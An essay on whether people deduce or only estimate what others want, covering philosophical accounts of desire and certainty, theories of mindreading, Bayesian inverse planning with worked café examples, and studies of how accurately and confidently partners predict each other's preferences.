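# Deducing or estimating what others want, and how certain an AI must be before acting on it

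## What it means to deduce a desire, and what it means to estimate one

People judge what others want many times a day, as when a parent decides that a baby wants to be fed or a waiter decides that diners want the bill. Philosophers and psychologists call the underlying ability mindreading, which Lavelle, in *Mindreading and Social Cognition*, defines as the ability to attribute psychological states to other people. The subject belongs mainly to philosophy and psychology, but economists have also long studied it. Artificial intelligence researchers have taken it up in recent years because a machine meant to help people needs a way to find out what they want.

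Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that nobody can deduce a person's preferences from behaviour alone. An observer has to add assumptions about what the person values or how rational they are. Many people reject this at first, and Armstrong admits that he found it counter-intuitive himself. After all, people constantly estimate each other's preferences. The person being observed often agrees with the estimate, and it helps to predict what they do next. Armstrong answers that observers can do this because they already share a set of assumptions with the people they observe. One reader of the exchange asked what accuracy rate would be acceptable: "Is the goal mathematical certainty or something else?"

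That is a good question, and answering it takes some care over words, since "want", "deduce" and "certain" all have looser and stricter uses.

### What there is to find out

A desire is a state of wanting something, and together with beliefs it explains what a person does. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, discusses an account that identifies desire by how it works with belief to produce action, not by any particular feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. Typically she will make herself a cup. If she can't have one yet, she will still feel the urge, enjoy the thought of tea, and keep thinking about it.

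Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes the state a desire. On the most popular theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. But a person can have this disposition without acting on it, so someone who observed only behaviour would miss some desires. Janet may crave a mango but stay at home because the shops are a nuisance, or because she wants something else more. The observer would also miss desires that no action could help satisfy, such as the desire that a committee decide in one's favour regardless of what one does.

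The theory also counts some dispositions as desires when they aren't. Dennis Stampe's example is a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves dispose him to serve that way. He fits the definition of wanting to double-fault, but he plainly doesn't want to. Other philosophers tie desire to pleasure instead. Galen Strawson thinks a creature could have desires without any disposition to act, so long as it had dispositions to feel pleased or displeased. If he is right, behaviour is only a sign of desire, and a creature could have desires that never show in its behaviour.

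A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. Nora may want both tea and coffee, and her preference is for the one she wants more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Under his definition, if Nora took tea when she could have had coffee, we can deduce that she prefers tea, and no later discovery could show otherwise. But this conclusion only restates the observation. It doesn't tell her host whether she wanted tea more, was being polite or misread the label. Economists have mostly declined to adopt Samuelson's definition. Even when a choice does express a settled preference, its purpose can remain unclear. Someone who takes wood over bricks might mean to burn it, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

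Values are what people care about across many situations, including ones they have never faced. They are harder to identify than a wish for tea, partly because nobody can observe situations that haven't happened. One commenter on Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants* calls "values" a pre-formal concept and offers only a working substitute, which is that a person's values are what the commenter would conclude they are, given far more information and time to reflect.

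Armstrong has a more radical doubt, which calls into question whether "estimate" is the right word, since there must be something to estimate. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* he denies that having a certain preference is a fact about the world. He regards it as an interpretation that observers adopt, and that humans adopt instinctively and in much the same way. His critic there, who writes as Veedrac, finds this hard to take seriously. Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and thinks anyone who denied that he has this preference would be wrong. Veedrac compares preferences to temperature. The scale is arbitrary, since there are endless ways to map temperatures onto numbers, including ways that run backwards, but some things are still hotter than others.

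Armstrong replies that people do have preferences in a subjective sense, which their empathy and self-reflection help to define. I think that concession is most of what Veedrac needs for judgements humans make about each other. If two friends disagree about whether Nora wants tea, then on either view one of them can be mistaken. The two views differ on observers who don't share the human instinct, which is why Armstrong is interested in machines.

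### Conclusions that follow, and conclusions that are likely

In a deduction, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. If everyone in a queue wants a ticket, and Maria is in the queue, then Maria wants a ticket. But the first premise is already a claim about what people want, and looking at the queue is not enough to establish it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) uses "induction" to mean inference based purely on statistics. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, she very probably speaks both, though she could belong to the other 4 per cent.

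Inference to the best explanation, or abduction, works without such figures. If Tim and Harry had a row that ended their friendship, and someone later reports seeing them jogging together, people naturally conclude that they have made up, because a reconciliation would explain the jogging better than anything else they can think of.

Most everyday judgements about desire resemble the jogging case and share its two weaknesses. The first is that a new fact can overturn the conclusion even though every original premise is still true. If we learn that Tim and Harry are former business partners with money matters left to settle, the conclusion no longer looks safe. Extra premises cannot undo a deduction, so if a new fact could overturn a conclusion about what somebody wants while everything the observer already believed stayed true, the observer did not deduce it. The second weakness is that the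 best explanation is only the best of those the observer has thought of. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen warned that it may be "the best of a bad lot". Someone who considers only whether a suitor wants love or money will settle on one of them, even if the suitor wants a residence permit.

Armstrong uses "deduce" in the everyday sense. When a reader remarked that people overrate their ability to guess each other's preferences, he agreed, but pointed out how much they do get right. If someone is red in the face, shouting at him and punching him, he wrote, "I deduce that they are angry and wish to do me harm". A logician would object to the verb because the evidence doesn't guarantee the conclusion. The attacker might be an actor who has mistaken him for someone else, or might be delirious and wish nobody any harm. A person under attack shouldn't spend long on these possibilities, but they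 fit everything he has seen.

He could turn the inference into a deduction by adding the premise that anyone who goes red, shouts and throws punches is angry and means harm. The argument would then be valid, but the doubt would now be about the new premise. Armstrong thinks some of his disagreements are of this kind. He says that B doesn't follow without assuming A, the other person says that A is obviously true, and both go on to accept B.

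The direction of the argument also matters. According to Lavelle, the early literature on mindreading assumed that explanations of behaviour take the form of deductive arguments. In her example, a man wants to marry his partner, believes that she wants to marry him, and believes that a "yes" to his proposal would commit her; therefore he proposes. The argument needs a further premise, that a person in his position does what he thinks will get him what he wants when nothing stands in the way. With that premise, his proposal follows from his desire and beliefs. But we can't deduce the desire from the proposal, since a man might also propose for a visa or on a dare. Anyone who starts from behaviour has to make this weaker inference, from action to desire.

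Estimating is also a form of reasoning. People reach estimates by inference, just as they reach deductions, but they hold an estimate with a probability below one, and further evidence can change it. Philosophers disagree about how to state the result. Some would conclude that Louise speaks both languages, others only that she does so with a probability of 0.96. They also disagree about whether the best explanation should be believed as true or only as probably true. On either view, the important difference is whether the premises guarantee the conclusion or only make it probable.

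Estimating a desire instead of deducing it does not fully answer Armstrong, though. He holds that behaviour alone is not enough to identify the sensible account of someone's preferences, even if the observer favours simpler hypotheses. If he is right, an estimate needs outside assumptions as much as a deduction does.

### Three things people mean by "certain"

Sometimes "certain" means that the premises entail the conclusion. Entailment is a relation between claims, so it holds whether or not anyone feels sure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) points out that grounds can raise a belief to a probability of 1 only if they have a probability of 1 themselves, and then something must make those grounds certain, and so on. The argument about Maria's ticket therefore can't make anybody surer of her wishes than they are of the claim about the queue.

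"Certainty" sometimes describes a feeling. In *Certainty*, Moon imagines Fred, who is sure that all vaccines are dangerous, and notes that he could be sure without any good evidence. *New Work for Certainty* likewise treats psychological certainty as strength of conviction, and contrasts it with epistemic certainty, which requires the believer to stand in a strong epistemic relation to what they believe. Either can occur without the other, as when a suitor feels sure of a love that isn't there, or someone with excellent evidence of being loved still doubts it.

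Sometimes people who say they are certain mean that they are sure enough to act. Descartes called this moral certainty, and the French version of his *Principles of Philosophy* describes it as certainty "sufficient to regulate our behaviour". People have it about things they never normally doubt, though they know that, absolutely speaking, these may be false. A host who pours Nora's tea without asking is certain in this sense. How much confidence an action requires depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do, and a mistake about tea would do very little.

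The reader who asked Armstrong about mathematical certainty was asking about entailment. The same reader also asked what rate of accuracy would be acceptable, which is a question about the practical standard illustrated by Descartes and the host. An observer can meet the practical standard without ever meeting the mathematical one.

### Whether an estimate can be knowledge

Fallibilists hold that a person can know something even when their justification doesn't rule out error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a probabilistic version, in which knowledge is fallible when its justification gives the belief a probability below 1. Suppose Nora's flatmate sees her fill the kettle and reach for the tea, and concludes that she wants some. If Nora does want tea, and the evidence is good enough, the flatmate knows it. If Nora is making the tea for a visitor and wants none herself,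 the flatmate had a reasonable belief but not knowledge, because even fallible knowledge has to be true.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists are fallibilists, and they tend not to be sceptics about knowledge or justified belief. Rescher (1998), in *Fallibilism*, similarly regards scientific claims as "inevitable estimates" but thinks that scientific knowledge is available, though always provisional. A milder fallibilism is more an attitude than a thesis. Leite, quoted in *Epistemic Fallibilism*, describes it as being open to the possibility of error and willing to give contrary arguments a fair hearing. In the flatmate's case, that would mean listening when Nora says the tea isn't for her.

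Infallibilists hold that knowledge leaves no room for error, but they disagree about how often people meet that standard. Peter Unger argued that people's beliefs are rarely or never certain, which would mean the flatmate almost never knows what Nora wants. Peter Klein agreed that knowledge requires certainty but argued that people can have it, so the flatmate might know. The flatmate can decide whether to get out a second cup without settling this disagreement about knowledge, because it doesn't change the probability that Nora wants tea.

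Terms from probability are more useful for that decision. A prior is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. For example, a waiter might think it 60 per cent likely that a regular customer wants tea. The posterior is the probability after taking the evidence into account, so if she arrives shivering, he might raise his estimate to 90 per cent. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove right. If the waiter is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the judgements he makes at 90 per cent will be correct. Checking this takes many orders, because even a well-calibrated waiter will sometimes expect tea when a customer wants coffee.

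## How people work out what someone else wants

When a regular customer arrives shivering and a waiter raises his estimate of the chance that she wants tea from 60 to 90 per cent, he must be relying on some connection between shivering and tea. He may have a general belief that cold people want hot drinks. He may imagine coming in from the cold himself and notice what he would want. Or he may feel that he can see what she wants without working it out. Philosophers and psychologists have based a different account of mindreading on each possibility.

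### Applying a theory of mind

On one account, people apply a folk theory of mind, a set of general principles about how beliefs, desires and actions fit together. Its supporters think we understand minds as scientists understand other things they can't observe, by using a theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997). Supporters disagree about where the theory comes from. Some think it is innate, while Alison Gopnik and others think children construct it by collecting evidence and revising their ideas, much as scientists do.

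A theory like this could support deductions from desires to actions, but the waiter has to reason from the customer's behaviour to a desire, so he ends up with an estimate. The theory's principles also have exceptions. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, discuss the common belief that if you tell people something, they know it. This is false when the speaker is joking or the listener doesn't hear, and there is no obvious end to such exceptions.

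Some philosophers object that this account misdescribes ordinary life. Victoria McGeer writes that we do not interact "as scientist to object, as observer to observed". Often we learn why people did something because they tell us, and we either believe them or don't. Defenders can reply that the theorising is unconscious, so we shouldn't expect to notice it, and that answers still need interpreting, since a guest who says "anything's fine" may not mean it. The critics seem right about how it feels to deal with other people, but that is weak evidence about how the mind understands them.

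### Simulating the other person

Simulation theorists think that we use our own minds as models of other people's. In Alvin Goldman's version, the observer picks an action to predict or explain, then feeds pretend beliefs and desires into his own decision-making. That process runs "off-line", so it produces a prediction instead of a movement. He then attributes those beliefs and desires to the other person. A host might pretend to have walked through the rain, as his guest did, and notice that he wants something hot.

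The host doesn't need a general rule about wet people and hot drinks, but his conclusion is still an estimate, because his guest may not be like him. Explaining an action takes more work than predicting one. Decision-making goes from desires to actions, so to explain what someone did, he has to imagine having different desires until he finds one that would have led him to do the same thing. More than one desire might fit.

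The main objection to simulation is that the host has to know what to pretend. If the guest can't stand tea, the host must leave out his own fondness for it, and he can't learn that by simulating. Apperly and colleagues argue that deciding which information is relevant is a deep problem that simulation doesn't solve. They accept that simulation can help when the question is narrow enough for the observer to be confident that the two people are alike in the ways that matter. Several philosophers have responded by combining the accounts, so that the host uses general knowledge about the guest to choose what to pretend and simulation to work out the rest. That seems sensible, though it leaves open how much each part contributes.

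Research suggests that even toddlers don't always project their own desires onto others. In a study by Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), toddlers offered another person the food she liked rather than the food they liked themselves. Steglich-Petersen and Michael, in *Why Desire Reasoning is Developmentally Prior to Belief Reasoning*, take this to show that even 18-month-olds understand that other people can have preferences they would never have themselves, such as a mother's preference for broccoli over crackers. They also describe an experiment by Wellman and Woolley (1990), who told two-year-olds stories about characters looking for things. When a character wanted something different from what the child wanted, 85 per cent of the children answered correctly on all three trials. When the character had a different belief from the child about where the thing was, only 45 per cent did.

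Some psychologists doubt that children this young understand desires as states of a particular person. A toddler might just think that it is good for Mummy to eat broccoli and good for herself to eat crackers. To test this, Moore and colleagues had children play a puzzle game against a puppet, in which the next card could help the child or the puppet but not both. Three-year-olds often said that the puppet wanted the colour they needed themselves. Rakoczy and colleagues (2007) suspected that the game was too complicated, so they designed easier tasks. In one, two characters in the same boat quarrelled about which way to go. Three-year-olds did much better on these tasks than on tasks about false beliefs. Steglich-Petersen and Michael think this largely undermines the sceptics' view, at least for three-year-olds. The broccoli result counts against the crudest kind of projection, but a toddler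 who had seen her mother enjoy broccoli could still be simulating her by pretending to like it too.

### Seeing what someone wants

On the perception account, we sometimes respond directly to another person's state of mind, without inferring it. If so, our judgement is neither a deduction nor an estimate, because it has no premises. It can still be mistaken, as judgements about what we see often are.

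The account offers a way out of a circle that Malle (2005) describes in *Three Puzzles of Mindreading*. We use behaviour to work out what people think and want, but we also use what they think and want to make sense of their behaviour. For example, tears at a funeral mean something different from tears after a joke, but to recognise a funeral we seem to need to know what the people there think they are doing. Malle answers that some behaviour is "transparent", meaning that we can understand a scream of pain, a laugh or a reach for an object from its physical setting, without inferring any mental state.

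But Malle thinks perception helps much less with desires. Emotions and perceptions are often effects of what is going on around a person, so the surroundings give an observer a good idea of them. Desires, beliefs and intentions mainly cause behaviour, and they can be particular to the person. An observer may see at once that a man is angry and still have no idea what he wants. Still, perception may only need to provide a starting point, and Malle agrees that observers can build harder inferences on the obvious cases.

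Even in the simplest of those cases, the observer can be wrong. In *Interacting mindreaders* (2012), the philosopher Stephen Butterfill describes two people at a low table, one of whom reaches for a duck. He argues that the other can know the goal of the reach without thinking about mental states. The evidence that would support this conclusion is that reaching like that is a normal way to get the duck, that no other way is much better, that people like her typically want such things, and that the reach would not serve any equally desirable goal just as well. All of this could be true while her goal was something else, because she has unusual tastes or has chosen a poor way of getting what she wants. This method also fails when the same action is the best way to achieve two things that people want about equally. The observer then needs some way to weigh one desire against another.

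### From an action to a probability

Bayesian inverse planning is a method for doing this. Planning starts with what someone wants and believes and arrives at an action. Inverse planning starts with the action and works back, using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(desire | action) ∝ P(action | desire) × P(desire)

The left side is the posterior, the middle term is the likelihood, and the last term is the prior. The likelihood is how probable the action would be if the person had that desire. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the observer calculates the product of likelihood and prior for each possible desire, then divides each product by their sum.

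Suppose a woman walks past a near café to a far one, and only the far one sells tea. An observer who knows nothing else about her starts with a prior of 0.3 that she wants tea and 0.7 that she wants coffee. He thinks the chance that she would walk to the far café is 0.9 if she wants tea and 0.2 if she wants coffee, since some coffee drinkers enjoy a walk. The product for tea is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and for coffee it is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. These add up to 0.41, so the posterior for tea is 0.27 ÷ 0.41, or 66 per cent, up from 30 per cent before he saw her pass the near café.

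If she does the same the next day, he multiplies by the likelihoods again. This gives 0.243 for tea and 0.028 for coffee, so the probability that she wants tea is about 90 per cent. This assumes that she wants the same drink on both days and that the trips are independent once we know which drink it is. If she had promised to meet a friend at the far café on both days, he would learn almost nothing new from the second trip.

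The answer also depends on the alternatives she had. If the near café has a long queue, a coffee drinker might go to the far one with probability 0.7. One trip there then raises the probability that she prefers tea to only 36 per cent, barely above the prior. With a queue like that every day, the observer would have to watch twelve trips to be as confident as he was after two trips without the queue. If he didn't notice the queue, he would be far too confident even if he calculated correctly.

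Her expression may tell him more about what she wants than where she walks does. Suppose the far café has run out of tea, and she frowns when she hears. If he thinks a tea drinker would have an 80 per cent chance of frowning and a coffee drinker a 10 per cent chance, the frown raises his estimate that she is a tea drinker to 94 per cent, from 66 per cent after one trip with no queue.

Deduction is the limiting case of this method. If nobody who wanted coffee would ever make the far trip, the product for coffee is zero and tea gets a probability of 1, whatever its prior, provided that wasn't zero. But this holds only if no other desire could have led to the trip, including desires the observer hasn't thought of. Suppose he allows a 5 per cent chance that she wants to see a friend who works at the far café, which would certainly take her there, and lowers coffee to 65 per cent to make room.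 Tea then drops from 100 per cent to 84, even if people who want coffee never go that far.

The ordinary case also involves a deduction, because the 66 per cent probability that she wants tea follows mathematically from the priors and likelihoods. The deduction proves only that probability, so she may still not want tea.

### Testing the method against people's judgements

So far the observer has assumed that the woman knows where to get tea. He might instead think there is only an even chance that she knows, and that if she doesn't, she will choose a café as a coffee drinker does. The likelihood of the far trip given tea would then drop to 0.55, and the posterior probability that she wants tea to 54 per cent. He therefore has to infer her beliefs and desires together. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, call this problem "ill-posed", because many combinations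 of belief and desire could explain the same behaviour. Their example is Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open. But perhaps he was almost sure it would be closed and needed the book badly enough to try anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due back tomorrow, he may only have wanted to use the drop box.

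A larger study, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), tested whether people's judgements follow the Bayesian pattern. Participants watched animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit his campus, which has only two parking spots. In one scenario, the student can see the Korean truck when he leaves his office, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

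Participants judged that the student wanted Mexican food most, although no Mexican truck was there. The researchers' model gave the same result. In the model, the student learns from whatever is in his line of sight and takes an efficient route to what he wants, with a small penalty for every step and an occasional poor choice. The model starts with roughly equal prior probabilities for many combinations of beliefs and desires, then gives more weight to those that make his path likely. He would have stopped at the first truck if he had wanted Korean food most, and he wouldn't have turned back if he had wanted Lebanese most.

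Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. The researchers compared the participants' average ratings with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions and ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Model | What it assumes | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
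|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | The student plans efficiently, given what he believes | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| TrueBelief | He already knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| NoCost | Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| MotionHeuristic | No mental states, only movement towards one truck or another | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The full model was clearly best on desires. On beliefs, the crude rule about movement did practically as well, although its predictions fell into two clusters and missed the gradations in people's answers. Nearly all of the full model's success with desires, the figure of 0.91, came from telling apart seven broad types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Among scenarios of the same type, which differed only in details of layout, its desire predictions had no detectable relation to people's ratings. But those ratings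 hardly varied within a type, so the model had little variation to predict.

A second experiment reversed the task. The researchers told 176 people which food carts someone preferred, and asked them to work out from his path where the carts were. Nobody had designed the full model for this task, but its correlation with people's answers was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the best of the simpler models.

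### What a good fit shows

These results are good evidence that people take into account what a person could see and might have believed, and how much effort each option would have taken. A rule like "she wants what she walks towards" can't explain why people said she wanted a truck that wasn't there.

But they don't show that people multiply priors by likelihoods in their heads. Baker and colleagues make this point themselves. Their claim is about what problem the mind solves, and a person could solve it by guessing at the beliefs, using that guess to work out the desires, and then revising the first guess. The philosopher Marc Slors warns of a "model-model fallacy", in which researchers describe a social process with a model of mindreading and then mistake features of the model for features of the process.

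The fit also cannot settle the dispute between theory and simulation. To estimate how likely a tea drinker is to walk to the far café, someone could apply a general principle about thirsty people, or could imagine wanting tea and judge whether the walk seemed worth it. Either method would supply the likelihood, and the calculation that follows would be the same.

The fit also doesn't show that people's judgements are true. The student was a triangle on a screen with no real desires, so the experiment measured how closely the model matched people's judgements, not how accurate such judgements are in daily life. The model assumes that the student is roughly rational, and the researchers left out five scenarios in which his path made no sense on that assumption. People see behaviour like that every day and still form some view of it.

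### Where the candidate desires come from

In the experiments, the researchers supplied a list of three possible desires, but outside the laboratory nobody supplies such a list. Apperly and colleagues argue that Bayesian models have succeeded only in "toy" worlds of this kind, and that drawing up a short list is a large part of mindreading.

They suggest that people do it in stages. General knowledge rules out many possibilities. A reader of *Anna Karenina*, for example, knows that Anna can't want a smartphone. A few plausible candidates then come to mind, and the mindreader picks the most appropriate one. In their example, Bruno has to organise a birthday present for Tulip, his head of department. He thinks she would like a wine-tasting class best, but it would draw attention to her fondness for alcohol in an office where some colleagues don't drink. He buys opera tickets instead, because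 she will be happy for everyone to know she likes opera.

In their view, a lifetime of dealing with other people shapes what comes to mind and teaches members of a group to find the same interpretations plausible. Their standard for mindreading is therefore whether others, including the person being interpreted, would accept the result. This is a practical standard, and they don't claim that agreement makes a judgement true. Tulip's whole department could agree that she loves opera, for example, when she has only been polite about it.

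Context can change which interpretation most people choose. Apperly and colleagues report a study in which Yeung (2024) showed adults a picture of a man with his daughter and asked which description fitted it best. With no further information, 60 per cent said he was focused on what she was saying, and 20 per cent said he was worried about news he had to give her. Another group saw the same picture after reading that he had invited her out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, and 80 per cent of them said he was worried. Each group had only twenty people, but the effect was large. In Bayesian terms, the added context gave the second group different priors.

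### What joining in adds

None of the observers described so far needed to interact with the person they were watching. Butterfill argues that people who can interact with someone can sometimes know things about that person's goals that an onlooker can't. Onlookers face what he calls the problem of opaque means. For example, if you don't know that bakers score loaves to stop them cracking, you may watch a baker do it closely and still not know what the cuts are for. You then can't do the step in inverse planning that estimates how likely the action would be given the right desire, because you don't know that the action serves that desire.

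He cites an experiment by Hare and Tomasello (2004) that may show the same difficulty in chimpanzees. The chimpanzees could find hidden food after watching someone try and fail to reach the right container, but they couldn't reliably find it when a person pointed. Possibly they understood what reaching was for but not pointing.

Interacting with someone can help people infer that person's goal when they can't work it out from the person's actions alone. For example, a parent is struggling to get a twin pram onto a bus when a stranger takes hold of the front wheels, makes eye contact and smiles. The street is too noisy for talking, but the parent can tell from the smile and raised eyebrows that the stranger means to do something together with him. The parent also knows that his own goal is to get the pram onto the bus and that he isn't about to change it, so he can infer that the stranger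 will have the same goal. If the stranger then tips the pram in a way that makes no sense to the parent, he still has good reason to think the tipping is meant to get it aboard.

Butterfill calls this inference "your-goal-is-my-goal" and says it isn't deductive. The stranger may have misunderstood what the parent is trying to do, or may disapprove and be offering help to divert him to something else. The inference is safer when the parent could reasonably be doing only one thing. If a cook has a large pile of carrots in a tidy kitchen, someone who offers to help almost certainly means to help chop them, but in a kitchen full of half-prepared ingredients the offer could mean several things. The stranger also had to work out the parent's goal before offering to share it, and she did that in the usual way, by watching him struggle with a pram beside an open bus door.

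## How accurate these judgements are, and how well people know it

Baker and colleagues couldn't check whether people were right about what an animated student wanted, but real people can say what they want. In a typical study of accuracy, one person rates how much he likes various things, someone who knows him predicts the ratings, and researchers count how many predictions match.

These mistakes bear on whether people deduce what others want. Someone who deduces a desire from true premises can't be wrong about it, so a wrong answer means that she was estimating or that one of her premises was false. We can't tell which from a count of mistakes, but in either case she had no guarantee of being right. We learn even less from correct answers, because good estimates are often right too.

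### Predicting a partner's tastes

Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, recruited dating couples who had been together for an average of a year and a half, and analysed the answers of 57 of them. One partner rated how much he or she enjoyed 37 activities, such as going to a bar, playing board games or cleaning a room, and the other predicted those ratings. The predictors got an average of 10.8 ratings exactly right, or 29 per cent, compared with the 14 per cent expected from random guessing.

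The result has held up well. Two decades later, in *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley gave the same list to two new groups of couples. Predictors who could use any method got an average of 11.9 right in one group and 12.2 in the other.

An exact match is a strict test, though. Someone who always guesses one point too high never scores a hit, yet she knows which activities her partner likes more than others. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* distinguishes tracking accuracy, which is how closely judgements rise and fall with the truth, from directional bias, which is a tendency to judge too high or too low. Tracking accuracy matters more for choosing between a bar and a board game. Swann and Gill measured something close to it with the correlation between predictions and answers, which averaged 0.57. The correlation was still 0.28 when they paired predictions with the answers of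 a random person of the same sex as the partner, so part of what the predictors knew was what people in general enjoy.

Knowing what most people like can predict someone's preferences about as well as their partner can. Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010), in *Older but not wiser*, asked 58 couples to predict each other's ratings of 118 dishes, films and kitchen designs on a four-point scale. Their predictions were right 40.2 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing. They did best on food, at 45.8 per cent, and worst on kitchens, at 33.1 per cent. Predicting the most popular rating for every item would have been right 39.9 per cent of the time, though this figure is slightly generous because the researchers worked out the most popular ratings from the participants' own answers. When younger participants tried to guess the most common rating among people like their partner,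 they were right for only a third of the items.

The psychologist William Ickes developed a way to test judgements about passing thoughts as well as settled tastes. Researchers record two people talking. Each then watches the recording alone, writes down what he was thinking at marked points, and guesses what the other wrote. Judges give each guess two points if its content is essentially the same, one if it is similar, and none if it is different. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men earned on average 20 per cent of the available points for their partners' thoughts. A man would get that score by guessing two thoughts in ten exactly and missing the rest, or by coming fairly close on four. Knowing someone seems to help. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* cites a 1992 study by Stinson and Ickes in which male friends guessed each other's thoughts more accurately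 than strangers did. A thought isn't always a desire, but a man who misses that his partner is thinking about the last train will probably miss that she wants to leave.

### How sure people are

Calibration is separate from accuracy. Scheibehenne and colleagues asked participants how many of their predictions they had got right. The average answer was 61.7 per cent (about 73 of the 118 ratings), but the true figure was 40.2 per cent (about 47). Participants would have been well calibrated as a group if they had said "about 40 per cent", even without knowing anything more about their partners. Someone who guessed at random and claimed 25 per cent would also be well calibrated, but their guesses would not help anyone choose a film.

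How overconfident people look depends partly on the question they are asked. Swann and Gill had people rate their confidence as they went through the activities, and the average rating was 80.5 per cent. When asked how many predictions had matched exactly, the same people answered 21.8 out of 37 on average, or 59 per cent, which was still twice the true figure. Perhaps they had been counting near misses when they rated their confidence.

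In *The overconfidence effect in social prediction*, Dunning, Griffin and colleagues (1990) avoided near misses by allowing only two responses to each situation. Participants predicted which response a roommate or someone they had interviewed would give, and estimated the probability that each prediction was right. To check that participants meant these probabilities, the researchers had them choose between betting on the prediction and betting on a simple game of chance. Participants were overconfident about both roommates and interviewees. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* puts the overconfidence at roughly 10 to 15 per cent, over more than 10,000 judgements in this study and a related one. If those are percentage points, people who say they are 80 per cent sure are right about 65 to 70 per cent of the time. This gap is much smaller than the one the couples showed, and it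 is probably the fairer measure, because each prediction here was either right or wrong.

Among the dating couples, confidence was mostly a poor guide to who judged best. The correlation between predictors' confidence and their accuracy was only 0.16 for activities and slightly negative for questions about the partner's abilities and looks, though it was 0.53 for questions about self-esteem. With so few couples, the study could easily have missed a modest relation elsewhere, and Swann and Gill acknowledge that Dunning and colleagues had found one.

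Some evidence also suggests that people's doubts about their accuracy are more reliable than their certainty. WashU's *Confidence is key to gauging impressions we make* describes a study in which people who were bad at guessing how a new acquaintance saw them were also less confident in their guesses. In research on first impressions by Jeremy Biesanz and his team, reported by Medical Xpress (2011), people who thought they were moderately accurate did as well as people who were highly confident.

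Time together seems to increase confidence more readily than accuracy. Swann and Gill also followed 40 college roommates who had started the semester as strangers. Over six weeks their average confidence rose from 63 to 70 per cent, but their accuracy did not reliably improve. In Scheibehenne and colleagues' study, older couples, together for about 41 years, were just as confident as younger couples, together for about two, but less accurate, at 36.5 per cent against 42.2. The researchers compared different couples at one time, so this doesn't prove that anyone got worse. The older couples may have been less accurate from the start, or may have had trouble because of their age.

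### Where the mistakes come from

Swann and Gill attribute the growing confidence to richer impressions, which people form as they learn more facts, even facts irrelevant to the question. For example, a man learns that his girlfriend gives to charity and goes to church, which together suggest a moral person. He then feels sure that she has had few sexual partners, although nothing he has learned bears on that. In a third study, of 55 people in relationships, they found that people in longer and closer relationships tended to have richer impressions, and those with richer impressions tended to be more confident.

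The boyfriend is treating behaviour as a sign of character. People do this even when they know the behaviour has another explanation. In an experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967), students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even students who knew that the writer had been assigned a side tended to think he believed what he had written. A host makes the same mistake if he sees a guest finish her liver and decides that she loves it, when any polite guest would have finished it. In Bayesian terms, the host has underestimated how likely a guest who dislikes liver is to finish it.

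Projection, or assuming that other people share one's own tastes, also causes errors, but it can improve predictions because one's own tastes are evidence about other people's, especially a partner's. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which spouses would have made better predictions by assuming that they agreed about everything. The couples in *Older but not wiser* were less alike. Partners gave the same rating to 34.5 per cent of the items, so assuming complete agreement would have been slightly less accurate than their actual predictions.

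People make errors when they project their own preferences onto someone whose preferences differ. Partners predicted each other's ratings correctly 57.4 per cent of the time on items where they agreed, and 31.2 per cent of the time where they disagreed. On the items where they disagreed, older participants guessed that their partner's rating matched their own 48 per cent of the time and guessed the correct rating only 26 per cent of the time. For younger participants, the figures were 37 and 34 per cent. This could explain much of the difference in accuracy between the age groups, since both groups were about equally accurate on items where partners agreed.

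People can also hold the right information and fail to use it. In *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, Lerouge and Warlop (2006) told predictors what someone thought of particular products. When the person was familiar, the predictors took in this information but based their predictions on their earlier beliefs about that person, which were less relevant. Dunning and colleagues found a related failure, in which people were most likely to be overconfident when they predicted that someone would act differently from most people. If 80 per cent of students would return a lost wallet, for example, you need more than a general impression that your roommate is selfish to bet that he wouldn't.

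### Asking instead of imagining

Across 24 experiments, Eyal and colleagues found no consistent evidence that people judge others more accurately when told to take the other person's perspective, which is the usual advice for understanding someone. In the nine experiments that tested opinions and preferences, the instruction slightly reduced accuracy by one measure and made no reliable difference by two others. Yet when the researchers described their tests to 336 people, about two-thirds predicted that participants given the instruction would be more accurate.

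The result fits the objection that imagining can't supply missing facts about the other person. It doesn't refute the simulation account of mindreading, because the experiments only tested whether telling people to simulate helps, and people in the comparison groups may have been simulating anyway.

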